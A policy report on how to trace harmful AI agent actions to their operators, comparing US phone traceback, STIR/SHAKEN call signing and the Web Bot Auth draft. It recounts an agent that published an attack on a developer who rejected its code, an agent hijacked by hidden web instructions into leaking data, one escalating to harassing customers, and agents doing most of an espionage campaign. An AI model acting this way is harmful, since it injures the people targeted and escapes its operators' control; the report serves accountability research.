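# Tracing AI agent misuse through carriers, payment networks, cloud hosts and agent identity schemes

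## What it takes to trace an AI agent's action to someone

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as placing phone calls, sending requests to websites, running code or making payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from ordinary software, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, applies a stricter test, under which a system must work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a broad goal, change things outside the conversation, and cope with a range of tasks.

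An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. An agent is not a legal entity, so nobody can sue or fine it, and a victim who wants redress needs a person or a company. Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent, then to an account, and finally to the legal person behind the account. Most proposals for doing this rely on intermediaries, the companies whose networks or services an action passes through on its way to the victim. The newest intermediary for agents is the model vendor, which runs a model on its own servers and sells access through accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls using a vendor's model the default way to deploy a capable agent, since it spares the operator the cost of running a model and gives access to the strongest ones.

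### One scam call, end to end

Suppose a man answers his phone and hears what sounds like his granddaughter. She says she has had a car accident and needs $3,000 sent to a certain bank account by tonight. The voice is synthetic, and no human is on the line.

The operator behind the call wrote instructions on whom to phone and what to ask for, and started the agent on a server rented from a cloud host. A voice platform, a company that connects speech software to phone lines, turns the man's words into text. The text goes to a model vendor, whose model generates a reply. The platform converts the reply to speech in the cloned voice, and a phone carrier puts the call on the network. The man then sends the money through his bank.

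After the call, the victim has a phone number (possibly a false one), the time of the call, his memory of the conversation and the details of the receiving account. Although he saw all of the harm, he can't identify the operator from this information.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a similar case from February 2026. Shambaugh, a software developer who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a blog post that attacked the developer's character. All of the agent's posts and code changes were public, but Shambaugh judged that "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible", because anyone can install the free software behind such agents on a personal machine. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously.

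### Four steps from the action to a person

To name the person behind the scam call, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. An agent acted. Software with an AI model inside it held the conversation, and no person was reading from a script.
2. A particular model session drove the agent. A session is a run of linked model calls, and one session among the many that a vendor serves at any moment produced the words the man heard.
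3. A particular account paid for that session.
4. A particular legal person, human or company, answers for that account.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path as two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legal principal. The finer division is useful because different parties hold the evidence for each step, and an investigator can succeed at one step but fail at the next.

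Websites can sometimes tell when an agent has acted. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site that logged how visitors opened connections, timed their requests and moved the mouse. A simple classifier trained on those logs distinguished six agent products from one another, from human visitors and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. The setting was controlled and the products were known, and an operator who writes custom software might not match any of them. The classifier also identifies only the product, not its operator. It separated three products that ran on the same OpenAI model, so it was detecting the software around the model, which thousands of operators may share.

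Agents could declare that they are AI, but many do not. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing this by default. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six used browser labels and network addresses that imitate human traffic. Operators have a reason not to disclose. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused an agent that declared itself as AI, and that most of those sites let the same agent in when it claimed to be a browser.

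Finding the model session is harder, and present evidence suggests that most attempts would stall there. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a vendor builds into a model's text, can at best show which model wrote something. As Chocron and colleagues point out, every customer of that model produces text with the same pattern. Some actions also involve more than one session. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an agent hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log contains the second agent's request but no trace of the first agent. According to the account Shambaugh later published, Rathbun's operator switched between models from several vendors, so no single company had a complete record of the agent's activity.

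Vendors log each session with its account, but in the scam call those records may not be enough to identify the customer. If the voice platform buys model access in bulk and resells it inside its own product, the vendor's records lead to the platform, which then has to work out which of its customers placed the call.

The account still has to lead to a person. Banks must check who their customers are, but Chan et al. observe that some online services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous user. Even a verified name can mislead, and He et al. warn of the straw principal, a real and identifiable person who lends their name to somebody else's agent.

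### Who records what

The five companies in the scam call each keep records for their own business reasons, chiefly billing and fraud control. What they keep varies with the company and the country, but a typical division looks like this:

| Company | What it typically records | What stays out of its view |
|---|---|---|
| Phone carrier | Calling and called numbers, start time, length of the call, and the customer or phone company that handed it over | What the two sides said, whether a machine was speaking, and which model wrote the words |
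| Voice platform | Customer account, billing details, phone numbers in use, the agent's instructions, often recordings or transcripts | Where the money went, and who really stands behind the customer account |
| Cloud host | Customer account, billing details, rental times of each server, network addresses, traffic volumes | What the program is for, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Payment network and its banks | Sending and receiving accounts, amount, time | The phone call, and whether the holder of the receiving account runs the agent or only lends the account |
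| Model vendor | Input, output, time, session and account for each model call | The phone call, the agent's other tools, and whatever the operator's software altered before sending |

The man can start from only two rows, using a phone number that the carrier can look up and an account number that the bank can look up. The vendor's log contains his words more or less as he spoke them, but he does not know which vendor to ask, and the log has no entry for his phone number. Joining the rows requires a detail that appears in more than one of them, such as a time, an amount or a distinctive phrase. Chocron and colleagues propose using the phrase. An authorised investigator would plant a distinctive signal, called a canary, in what the agent reads, and the vendor would search its logs for it.

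The records needed for a trace may also not exist. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) noted that some cloud providers already sold business customers access to language models without logging, and that Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours. A victim who took a week to report a scam call would be too late. The paper also suggests that cloud hosts might detect agents by how much computing power they use, though this works for very large deployments, and a small scam operation would be unlikely to stand out.

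### Careless and malicious operators

The granddaughter call is deliberate fraud, but plenty of harm will also come from operators who didn't intend any. Chocron and colleagues treat this difference in intent as the one that most shapes the tracing problem. They draw the distinction regardless of how bad the harm is or who is liable.

One of their examples of a careless operator is a firm that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. In another, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to someone else's service and slows it down for everyone. A third agent reads a web page containing a stranger's hidden instructions and starts sending out private data. The investigator then finds the operator's account, even though the stranger caused the harm.

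A careless operator has no reason to hide. The account is probably in a real name, the agent passes on what it reads without disguising it, and a warning from the vendor may be enough to solve the problem. A malicious operator may open accounts under false names, rewrite incoming text before the vendor receives it, or spread the work over several vendors. Any tracing method therefore needs a separate assessment for each kind of operator, since good results against careless operators are little evidence that it works against malicious ones.

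To the target, an attack that an operator ordered can look identical to one that an agent wrote without direction. After reading the operator's statement, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack with no direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it without an agent. The operator claimed to have given the agent only replies of five to ten words, and left it running for six days after the attack appeared. The operator's statement therefore did not settle whether the operator had directed the attack, or completely rule out that a human had written it.

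### What speed and scale change

Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are no harder to identify than people. Agents use the same phone lines, networks and accounts as humans and leave much the same records. Tracing either is difficult because separate organisations hold different pieces of the evidence. In the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, the victim and the vendor each investigated their own half before the two connected. People who use synthetic voices can also be caught. In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer, along with family members and a bodyguard, on suspicion of cloning officials' voices for extortion, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). That case involved no autonomous agent, but the man who hears his granddaughter faces the same deception.

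Existing methods can work for a single incident. Investigators gather platform records, trace payments and use court orders. Agents increase the number of incidents, because one operator can run many agents at once, while a human fraudster makes one call at a time. If ten thousand people get the granddaughter call in an evening, investigators who must send separate requests to five companies for each victim will not keep up.

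How far this has already happened is less clear. Chocron and colleagues offer an analogy from software security, where reports of new vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025, yet its backlog still grew. These figures illustrate how a manual process can fall behind as volume rises, but they don't measure agent incidents. More direct evidence comes from an espionage campaign detected in September 2025 by Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models. In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that the attackers used Claude Code against around thirty organisations at once and that agents carried out 80 to 90% of the work. They expect later agents to tailor each attack to its target, which would remove the shared features that let investigators recognise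 two incidents as part of the same campaign.

A high volume of activity can also help the investigator, but only while the operator keeps to a few accounts. If one account makes ten thousand calls, a carrier or voice platform can notice the pattern without any victim's report, and one successful trace may then resolve thousands of complaints.

### Before the act or after it

A system can establish who operates an AI agent before the agent acts, or an investigator can look for the operator after harm is done. Chan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024, separating identifiers attached to an agent's actions from activity logs used after an incident. Identification beforehand burdens every operator and exposes information about them, though the great majority will never harm anyone. Tracing afterwards avoids burdening these harmless operators, but it depends on records that still exist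 and companies willing to search them.

The two can be combined. Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which ties the car to an owner from the start without showing passers-by the owner's name. They suggest that an internet phone call could carry such a link, with the name visible only to authorised parties. If the granddaughter call had carried one, the man would have learned nothing more that evening, but the police would have needed fewer steps to trace the call to someone.

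These choices have led to four positions. The first is to trace misuse afterwards by following intermediaries' records back from the harm, as US phone companies already do with illegal calls. The second is to sign an agent's traffic at the source with a verifiable mark, which in some designs is an agent ID that identifies who is responsible for the agent. The third is to require payment networks and cloud hosts to identify their customers before an agent can spend money or run. The fourth, which opposes the other three, is that society should not rely on intermediaries, because the operators who do the most damage will find ways around them.

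Their disagreements come down to five questions, most of which the granddaughter call already raises:

- Do signatures say who is really acting, or only which company vouched for the traffic?
- Does the trail survive an intermediary that will not help, such as a foreign carrier that ignores requests?
- Must a harmful agent use a company that keeps records at all, when an operator can run a freely downloadable model on private hardware?
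- Can investigators join the separate records of carrier, bank and vendor to find one account?
- Does that account lead to the person responsible, or to a straw principal, a stolen identity or a careless owner whose agent somebody else hijacked?

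## The case for tracing back after the harm

US phone companies have traced illegal calls back to the caller for about a decade. Each company looks up which company handed it the call, until one can name the customer. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), a consortium of phone companies led by the trade association USTelecom, operates the system. People who want to trace AI agents after the harm can point to it as an existing system with legal backing and about 5,000 traces a year.

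Supporters point out that phone companies already keep the necessary records for billing, so tracing a call doesn't require building a register of callers or changing how calls travel. Investigators need only a way to question the companies in the right order and a rule that the companies must answer.

Honest callers also disclose nothing in advance beyond what they gave their phone company to open an account. A trace starts only after somebody reports a harmful call, and it concerns only that call. According to the Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop*, a web page for South-East Asian governments, each company receives the two phone numbers, the date and time, and a reference number, and reports only who handed it the call. Bills and identity documents stay with the companies that hold them.

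Supporters add that a small sample of calls can expose a whole campaign. Nomorobo, a call-blocking company, collects unwanted calls on a set of monitored phone lines called a honeypot. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) counts almost 2.8 million calls to those lines in one year about Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. Many companies placed these calls, but an investigator would need to trace only a few from each.

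This argument applies only partly to agents. It holds while an operator uses a few accounts and makes similar calls, but if the agents word every call differently, each trace may solve only one case.

Even a severe critic of US robocall policy rates traceback highly. Tom Walker, who led fraud investigations at AT&T and T-Mobile US for 20 years, accuses the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, of hiding its failures, but he still calls traceback "the single most effective means of reducing illegal robocalls". Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for 'Intentionally' Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, a combative article in the trade press, quotes this judgement but rejects it on the grounds that too few traces lead to any action against the criminals. Both accept that a trace can find the source, but they disagree about what happens afterwards.

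### From subpoenas to a duty to answer

Government investigators once had to send a separate subpoena to every company in the call chain, according to the FCC's 2025 report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information*. In an FCC example quoted on the ITG's workshop page, a traceback took less than 24 hours to do what would have required at least four subpoenas and two to three months.

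The phone companies began this work voluntarily. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), Rupy dates his part in developing the ITG to 2014. Congress gave the work a legal basis in the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019 and required the FCC to register a single consortium to trace suspected illegal robocalls, meaning calls that use an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. The FCC chose the ITG on 27 July 2020, and the group keeps the role until the FCC picks another, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026).

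Every spring the FCC invites rivals to apply to replace the ITG as the registered consortium. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent* (2026) requires applicants to show that they are neutral and competent, supply written best practices, and commit to focusing on fraudulent, abusive or unlawful traffic. Nobody applied in 2024. In 2026 the FCC had to choose by 24 August only if a rival applied. An FCC order (2026) issued three days after that date still named the ITG as the registered consortium and cited its 2023 selection, so the ITG appears to have kept the role without a new selection.

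Since May 2021, FCC rules have required phone companies to respond to traceback requests in a timely manner, and since 8 January 2024 they have had to respond within 24 hours. They must also promise to do so when they file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a US register. Other phone companies may not accept calls from a company that has no filing there. A company that ignores traceback requests can have its filing removed, which cuts it off from the US phone network.

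### One question at each hop

Only certain parties can ask for a trace. They include the large phone companies on the ITG's steering committee, firms such as YouMail and Nomorobo that spot suspicious calls to their subscribers, and law enforcement agencies. Businesses and public bodies that scammers impersonate can also ask, though the ITG may charge them a fee. The ITG can also open a case itself. Its staff first check that the source is credible, that the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and that the case justifies the effort.

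The man who received the call from his supposed granddaughter is not on this list. He would have to persuade the police, or perhaps his phone company, to ask on his behalf. If the police agreed, the trace would run as follows:

1. The police submit the number that appeared on the man's screen, his own number, the time of the call and a description of what happened.
2. The ITG opens a case in its secure online portal and notifies the man's phone company, known as the terminating provider.
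3. That company finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that handed it over.
4. The ITG puts the same question to that upstream company, which enters the next name.
5. The questions continue until the originating provider, the company that serves the caller, identifies its customer, or until the trail reaches a dead end.

Because each company knows only its immediate neighbour, the ITG has to trace the call one company at a time. A false number on the screen doesn't stop the trace, because the companies use the number to find the record of the call, and it doesn't matter who owns it. When a trace is complete, the ITG may refer the case to the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Justice or state attorneys general.

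The same procedure works for almost any kind of call. *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* describes an anonymous threat to a rural high school in West Virginia in 2025. The state police did not know which phone company to contact. The ITG traced the call within hours, the police established that it was not local, and the school could reopen to the pupils' families. Bercu directs the ITG and was asking Congress to support it, so he had reason to pick a success. The example still shows that the ITG can trace a call without knowing in advance what kind of caller to look for, which is an advantage when AI agents cause harms that nobody has seen before.

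### What the numbers show

The ITG reports to the FCC every year. In its letter on 2024, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) gave these figures:

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of targeted live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per robocall trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Phone companies identified | 699 | 714 |
| Of these, companies new to the ITG | 270 | 275 |
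| Completed traces after which the provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and similar demands that the ITG received | 198 | 330 |

The number of robocall traces hardly changed, while live-call traces more than doubled and reached 28% of the total. In a live scam call, a person talks to the victim, often using stolen details. The granddaughter agent falls between the two categories because its voice is artificial but it holds a conversation and targets one victim.

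Law enforcement agencies are using the results more. Their demands for ITG records rose by two thirds in a year, and more than 800 of the 5,014 traces in 2024 began with a referral from them. Less encouragingly, the share of completed traces that led to a warning or a cut-off fell from 84% to 69%, and the share of all traces must be lower.

YouMail's chief executive puts unwanted telemarketing and scam calls at nearly 30 billion a year in Digital IT News' *YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December*, which means there is roughly one robocall trace for every eight million calls. Tracing so few calls can work only if most of them come from large campaigns.

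Totals for 2025 are harder to find. Rupy cites the ITG's filing for that year, dated 1 May 2026, on how call signatures help with tracing, but gives no counts from it. *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, by the phone-software company TransNexus, summarises patterns from an earlier ITG presentation to the FCC. Fewer than 10% of traces in 2025 ended with a foreign origin, compared with about half in 2020. The ITG also came across 30 or more new phone companies in an average month. Since the companies state their own country, part of the apparent move to the US may be foreign operations with American paperwork. Bercu told Congress that fraudsters use shell companies to appear American.

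### Have scam calls fallen by 80 percent?

USTelecom, the trade association that leads the system, makes the boldest claim for it. Its policy leaflet, *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud*, puts scam robocalls "down over 80 percent from peak levels" and credits tracebacks together with other industry and government efforts. The leaflet doesn't give the date of the peak or the source of the data. But in June 2025 Bercu, who is also a senior vice president of USTelecom, used YouMail's data to tell Congress that scam robocalls were about 50% below their March 2021 peak.

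Other measures give a mixed picture:

- Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls rose in fiscal 2025 but were still nearly half the 2021 volume, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), a law firm's summary. Commsrisk looked only at robocall complaints, month by month, and found that they doubled between December 2024 and September 2025.
- Complaints to the FCC about falsified caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180. Complaints about sales calls to people on the do-not-call list fell by only 25%.
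- The total number of robocalls, lawful ones included, has stayed between 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, as SecureWorld's *52.5B Robocalls in 2025* reports from YouMail's index.

Scam robocalls have probably fallen a lot, though a fall of half is easier to defend than one of four fifths. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to traceback, because phone companies introduced several other defences in the same years. Bercu himself also credits call blocking, signed caller ID and the Robocall Mitigation Database. Single enforcement actions can have large effects too. Rupy describes a campaign that placed more than five billion car-warranty calls in three months of 2021. When the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters and ordered all US phone companies to act against the calls, the volume dropped by 80% within a day. Traces can supply the evidence for such an order, but the drop came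 when the companies stopped carrying the calls.

Criminals may also have changed their methods. Nomorobo points to the rise of scam texts, and Bercu describes a shift from mass robocalls to live calls that target particular people. He told Congress that fraud losses, including those from scams that begin outside the phone network, rose by 25 to 30% in the year before his testimony. Total harm could increase despite an 80% fall in robocalls if the remaining calls are better targeted. This matters for AI agents because they can hold a tailored conversation for the price of a robocall.

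### The robocall that imitated President Biden

The best-known trace of an AI-generated call began in New Hampshire. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in it. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid $150 for the recording. The message was fixed and no agent was involved, but the calls posed the same tracing problem as the granddaughter call, because both used a synthetic voice and somebody else's number.

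The ITG traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, and Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company. New Hampshire's attorney general named both companies on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. Life Corporation had placed the calls for somebody else. Kramer's name became public later that month, when the magician who had made the recording told NBC News that Kramer had hired him. Kramer then admitted he was behind the calls.

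Lingo had signed the calls with an A, the highest of three grades by which a phone company vouches for a caller. An A means the company knows its customer and the customer has the right to use the number shown. The number belonged to someone other than Lingo's customer, so the FCC concluded that Lingo should not have given the calls an A. The incorrect grade did not prevent the trace, because Lingo's own records showed who had bought the service.

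The penalties took longer. In May 2024 the FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. Lingo settled for $1 million on 21 August. The FCC confirmed Kramer's full fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act on 30 September, and on 3 December it referred the debt to the Department of Justice, as it does when someone fails to pay. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts.

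Nobody at the trial disputed who had ordered the calls, so the acquittal does not count against tracing. Kramer was fairly easy to trace, however, because he bought an ordinary commercial service from American companies that kept records and answered questions. He falsified the number but took few other precautions, so he falls somewhere between the careless and the malicious operator.

### What a traceback body for agents would need

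Part of the existing tracing system already covers AI agents that make phone calls. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally bans calls using such voices without the recipient's consent. The ITG could therefore trace the granddaughter call today. The trace would probably end at the voice platform, because the platform is the originating carrier's customer. The 24-hour rule does not require the platform to say whose agent was speaking unless the platform counts as a phone company. An agent that breaks into a server or publishes a defamatory post falls outside the ITG's work.

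A body for agents would have to take over at that point. No regulator appears to have registered one, so its design is extrapolated from the phone system. As a starting point, the ITG's workshop page has advice for governments that want to trace calls: designate one body to run the traces, give companies a legal basis for sharing data, create a sanction that does not require proof of fraud, and set up a supply of complaints. Prosecution can come later, so that it does not hold up the rest.

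Membership would have to be much broader than the ITG's. All five kinds of company in the granddaughter call, and the companies that resell their services, would need to join. Otherwise a trace that reached a vendor could stop at a reseller with no duty to answer. An FCC advisory (2026) addresses the same gap in telephony. Mobile brands that resell another network's voice service must file in the Robocall Mitigation Database and answer traceback requests themselves.

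The tracing body would have to be run by somebody neutral. Commsrisk questions the ITG's independence because USTelecom has financial ties to the big mobile operators, and the ITG was tracing more and more illegal calls to those operators. A consortium funded by the large model vendors would face the same suspicion whenever a trace led to one of them.

The request format is the hardest part of phone tracing to copy for AI agents. Every phone company on a call's route has a record of the call with the same two numbers and time, so one short request works for all of them. An agent's action has no common label, and a model vendor would need a time window and some of the words spoken, or a canary, to find it. The request would have to carry the search details for every kind of member under one reference number, and each company should see only the details it can use.

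An agent's route also branches, whereas a phone call follows a single line. The voice platform has a customer, but it also buys model access from a vendor and may rent servers from a cloud host. Asking the platform "Who handed this to you?" would therefore produce an incomplete answer. It would be more useful to ask which account the company was serving and which other companies supplied part of the service. Each answer could open several new lines of inquiry, so the body would need a rule for when to stop.

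Searching a vendor's logs for words means searching conversations, which phone tracebacks never do, so supporters would lose some of their privacy argument. As a safeguard, the vendor could return only an account reference and release the customer's name after a court order. The workshop page recommends a similar division for phone calls across borders, where the trace identifies the companies on the route and national legal process identifies the customer. The law would also have to protect companies that answer in good faith. A provision of the Communications Act lets US phone companies share customer records to combat fraud, but both Bercu and Rupy still asked Congress for more protection from lawsuits over tracebacks.

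Deadlines would depend on how long companies keep their records. If every company in an average phone trace took its full 24 hours, the last one would receive the question after about four days. Some model access has come with logs that lasted only 72 hours, or with no logs, so a 24-hour rule would not be enough. The body could tell all likely members on the first day to preserve whatever matches the time and description, then ask its questions in order. Or a regulator could set a minimum retention period, which would mean storing the conversations of many people nobody suspects.

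Finally, there must be a penalty for ignoring traceback requests. Under the FCC's procedure, a phone company that ignores them gets a notice and a chance to fix the problem, then a public order with 14 days to comply. If it still does nothing, the FCC removes it from the database and other phone companies must refuse its calls. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC did this to eight companies on 13 November 2026. The FCC does carry out the threat, but slowly, since some of the ignored requests dated from February 2024.

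Disconnection works because a phone company is useless if no other phone company will take its calls. A model vendor doesn't depend on its rivals in this way, but it does need card networks to collect its fees and often cloud hosts to run its models. A regulator could order those companies to stop serving a vendor that never answers trace requests. That penalty might be appropriate for a small reseller. For a vendor with millions of lawful customers, the damage would be far out of proportion to a few missed requests. Fines that rise with each unanswered request would be a more credible threat.

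## The case for signed identity at the source

A traceback starts after somebody has reported harm, and it needs information from every company on the route. Supporters of signing want each call or web request to carry part of that information in a digital signature made where it began. The receiving company could then check who vouched for the call or request before the phone rang or the page loaded.

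A digital signature depends on two matching keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a specific message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If a single character changes after signing, the check fails. Signing does not encrypt the message, so it stays readable.

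With reliable signatures, recipients could refuse or slow down suspicious traffic before it did harm. Investigators would have a name to start from, even if the companies that relayed the traffic had deleted their records. Phone carriers have the most experience with signing at the source.

### How a phone company signs a call

US phone companies sign caller ID information under two sets of standards, known together as STIR/SHAKEN. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, developed STIR. The telecoms standards body ATIS and the SIP Forum produced SHAKEN, which specifies how phone companies apply STIR. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing stricter rules, US phone companies must use the standards wherever their networks run on internet technology, unless they have an exemption. The system doesn't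 work on older equipment.

For the granddaughter call, signing would go like this:

1. The voice platform hands the call to its carrier, the originating provider, along with the number to display.
2. The carrier decides how far it can vouch for the platform and the number, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
3. The carrier's software writes these details into a short token called a PASSporT, signs it with the carrier's private key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
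4. The token travels with the call, through any companies in between, to the man's own phone company.
5. That company fetches the carrier's certificate, a document that ties a public key to a named company. It checks that an approved authority issued the certificate, and then uses the key to check the signature.
6. If the check succeeds, the man's phone company can use the attestation level when it decides whether to block or label the call.

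The token is small. Its standard fields are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| orig | The calling number |
| dest | The called number |
| iat | The time of signing |
| attest | The attestation level |
| origid | A reference code that helps the carrier find where the call entered its network |
| x5u | The address of the carrier's certificate |

The carrier signs the token but does not encrypt it, so every company that handles the call and any investigator who obtains a copy can read it without a secret key. The FCC's notice mistakenly describes the carrier as encrypting this information and the receiving company as decrypting it.

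The attestation levels have these meanings:

- **A (full):** the carrier knows its customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number.
- **B (partial):** the carrier knows its customer but can't confirm the right to the number.
- **C (gateway):** the carrier knows only where it received the call, for example from a foreign phone company.

The customer here is the carrier's direct customer, which in the granddaughter call is the voice platform. The platform may have the right to use a number it rents out, so the carrier could honestly give the scam call an A. Carriers can also give an A without good grounds, as Lingo did for the Biden robocall. In either case, the signature identifies the carrier that put the call on the network, and a trace can start there.

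To make the levels mean more, the FCC proposed in May 2026 to write them into federal rules and specify what a carrier must do before assigning each one. In October 2025, it had also proposed that a phone company that displays an A on a customer's phone should send the caller's verified identity with it. Under such a rule, the man might have seen a company's name on a call that was supposedly from his granddaughter.

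### Who may sign calls

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a signature is useful only if somebody controls who gets a certificate. The phone industry divides this job between three kinds of organisation. The Governance Authority, an industry body, sets the policies and decides when a company can lose its right to sign. It selects the Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, which checks applicants and gives those it approves a credential called a Service Provider Code token. Approved companies take this token to a Certification Authority, one of 11 in April 2026, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so a phone company has to keep showing that it holds a valid token.

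The Governance Authority, STI-GA, reported more than 1,900 participating phone companies in 2025. Over 550 joined that year, compared with a little over 100 in 2024. Most of the 2025 group joined after the FCC ordered phone companies to sign calls with their own certificates. Until then, a carrier could have its calls signed with another company's certificate, so the signature identified that company instead of the carrier. Outside firms may still do the technical work, but the carrier must choose the attestation level and the certificate must be its own.

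STI-GA argues that signing calls makes traceback faster, because the signature directly identifies the company where the call originated. The reasoning is sound, since investigators can skip most of the hops in a trace if the signature is intact when the call arrives. But STI-GA gives no figures for the time saved, and it says that signing was never meant to be a "silver bullet".

Supporters also value the power to expel a signer, although most of the revocations described here were for missing payments or data. In 2025 the Policy Administrator revoked the credentials of 99 companies that had not paid their fees and 99 that had not supplied the data used to calculate those fees. Some later paid or supplied the data and regained their credentials. Only seven companies lost their credentials because the FCC had deleted their filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, although the FCC had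 ordered the removal of more than 2,000 filings in December 2024. Most of those filings belonged to companies that did not sign calls, and some companies refiled or had a second filing under an affiliate's name.

### How an agent signs a web request

Websites have had no comparable way to check who sends them automated traffic. A bot can give its name in a text field called the User-Agent, but any other bot can copy that name. Some companies publish the network addresses their bots use. These lists are hard to interpret when the addresses belong to a cloud host that rents them to many customers. A shared password would work for a few partners, but a bot that visits millions of sites can't arrange one with each.

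Web Bot Auth is a set of draft standards that would replace these methods with signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the main protocol:

1. The company that provides the agent generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard location on its website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover. At a minimum these are the address of the site it is visiting and the Signature-Agent header, a line that tells the site where to find the directory.
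3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. It signs all of this with the private key.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of what it covers, and the location of the directory.
5. The website fetches the directory over a secure connection, finds the key that matches the fingerprint, and checks the signature and its expiry time. It can store the key, so later requests need no new fetch.
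6. The site then decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

If the site can't reach the directory, Meunier and Major recommend treating the request as unverified rather than as having a failed signature, since a broken server doesn't prove that the sender is dishonest.

How much a signature proves depends on which parts of the request it covers. Anyone who sees a signature that covers only the site's address can copy it and reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An agent can optionally narrow the signature to a particular page and type of request, and include a digest, a short code computed from the request's content. These additions matter for attribution. If the MJ Rathbun agent had published its attack on Shambaugh with only the minimum signature, the signature would not have covered the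 text of the post.

A phone company needs permission to sign calls, but anyone with a website can publish a key for Web Bot Auth. This makes the system cheap for small developers and lets an agent visit a site that has no record of it, but an operator with a bad reputation can start again under a new domain. Meunier and Major accept this, and say that their protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their clients. The protocol also has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The owner can delete it from the directory, but websites may accept it until their stored copies expire.

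Honest operators have a reason to sign. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that some sites refuse agents that declare themselves as AI. A site that can verify an agent's provider can admit the agents it trusts without admitting their imitators. A well-behaved agent can then keep its reputation even when its keys or network addresses change.

### Support for Web Bot Auth

The protocol is still an IETF working group draft, dated 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major intend it for the standards track, the IETF's route to a formal standard. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google, so companies that could deploy the protocol widely are helping to write it.

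Some companies already use these signatures. Cloudflare has accepted them in its verified bots programme since 2025, and OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests. Visa's protocol for shopping agents builds on the same method. The draft still includes instructions for an older form of the Signature-Agent header, because existing software sends it. Small sites don't need to check signatures themselves, since a company such as Cloudflare can do this before passing the request on.

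A valid signature from ChatGPT agent shows that OpenAI vouches for the request, but doesn't identify the customer who set the task. Operators who run agents on their own machines could sign requests with their own domains, which would make the requests easier to trace to them.

A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let a bot's provider publish a file about the signer, including its name, contact addresses, purpose and expected traffic. Other organisations could compile lists of these files. An investigator might find a contact address useful, but the provider writes the file itself and nearly every field is optional.

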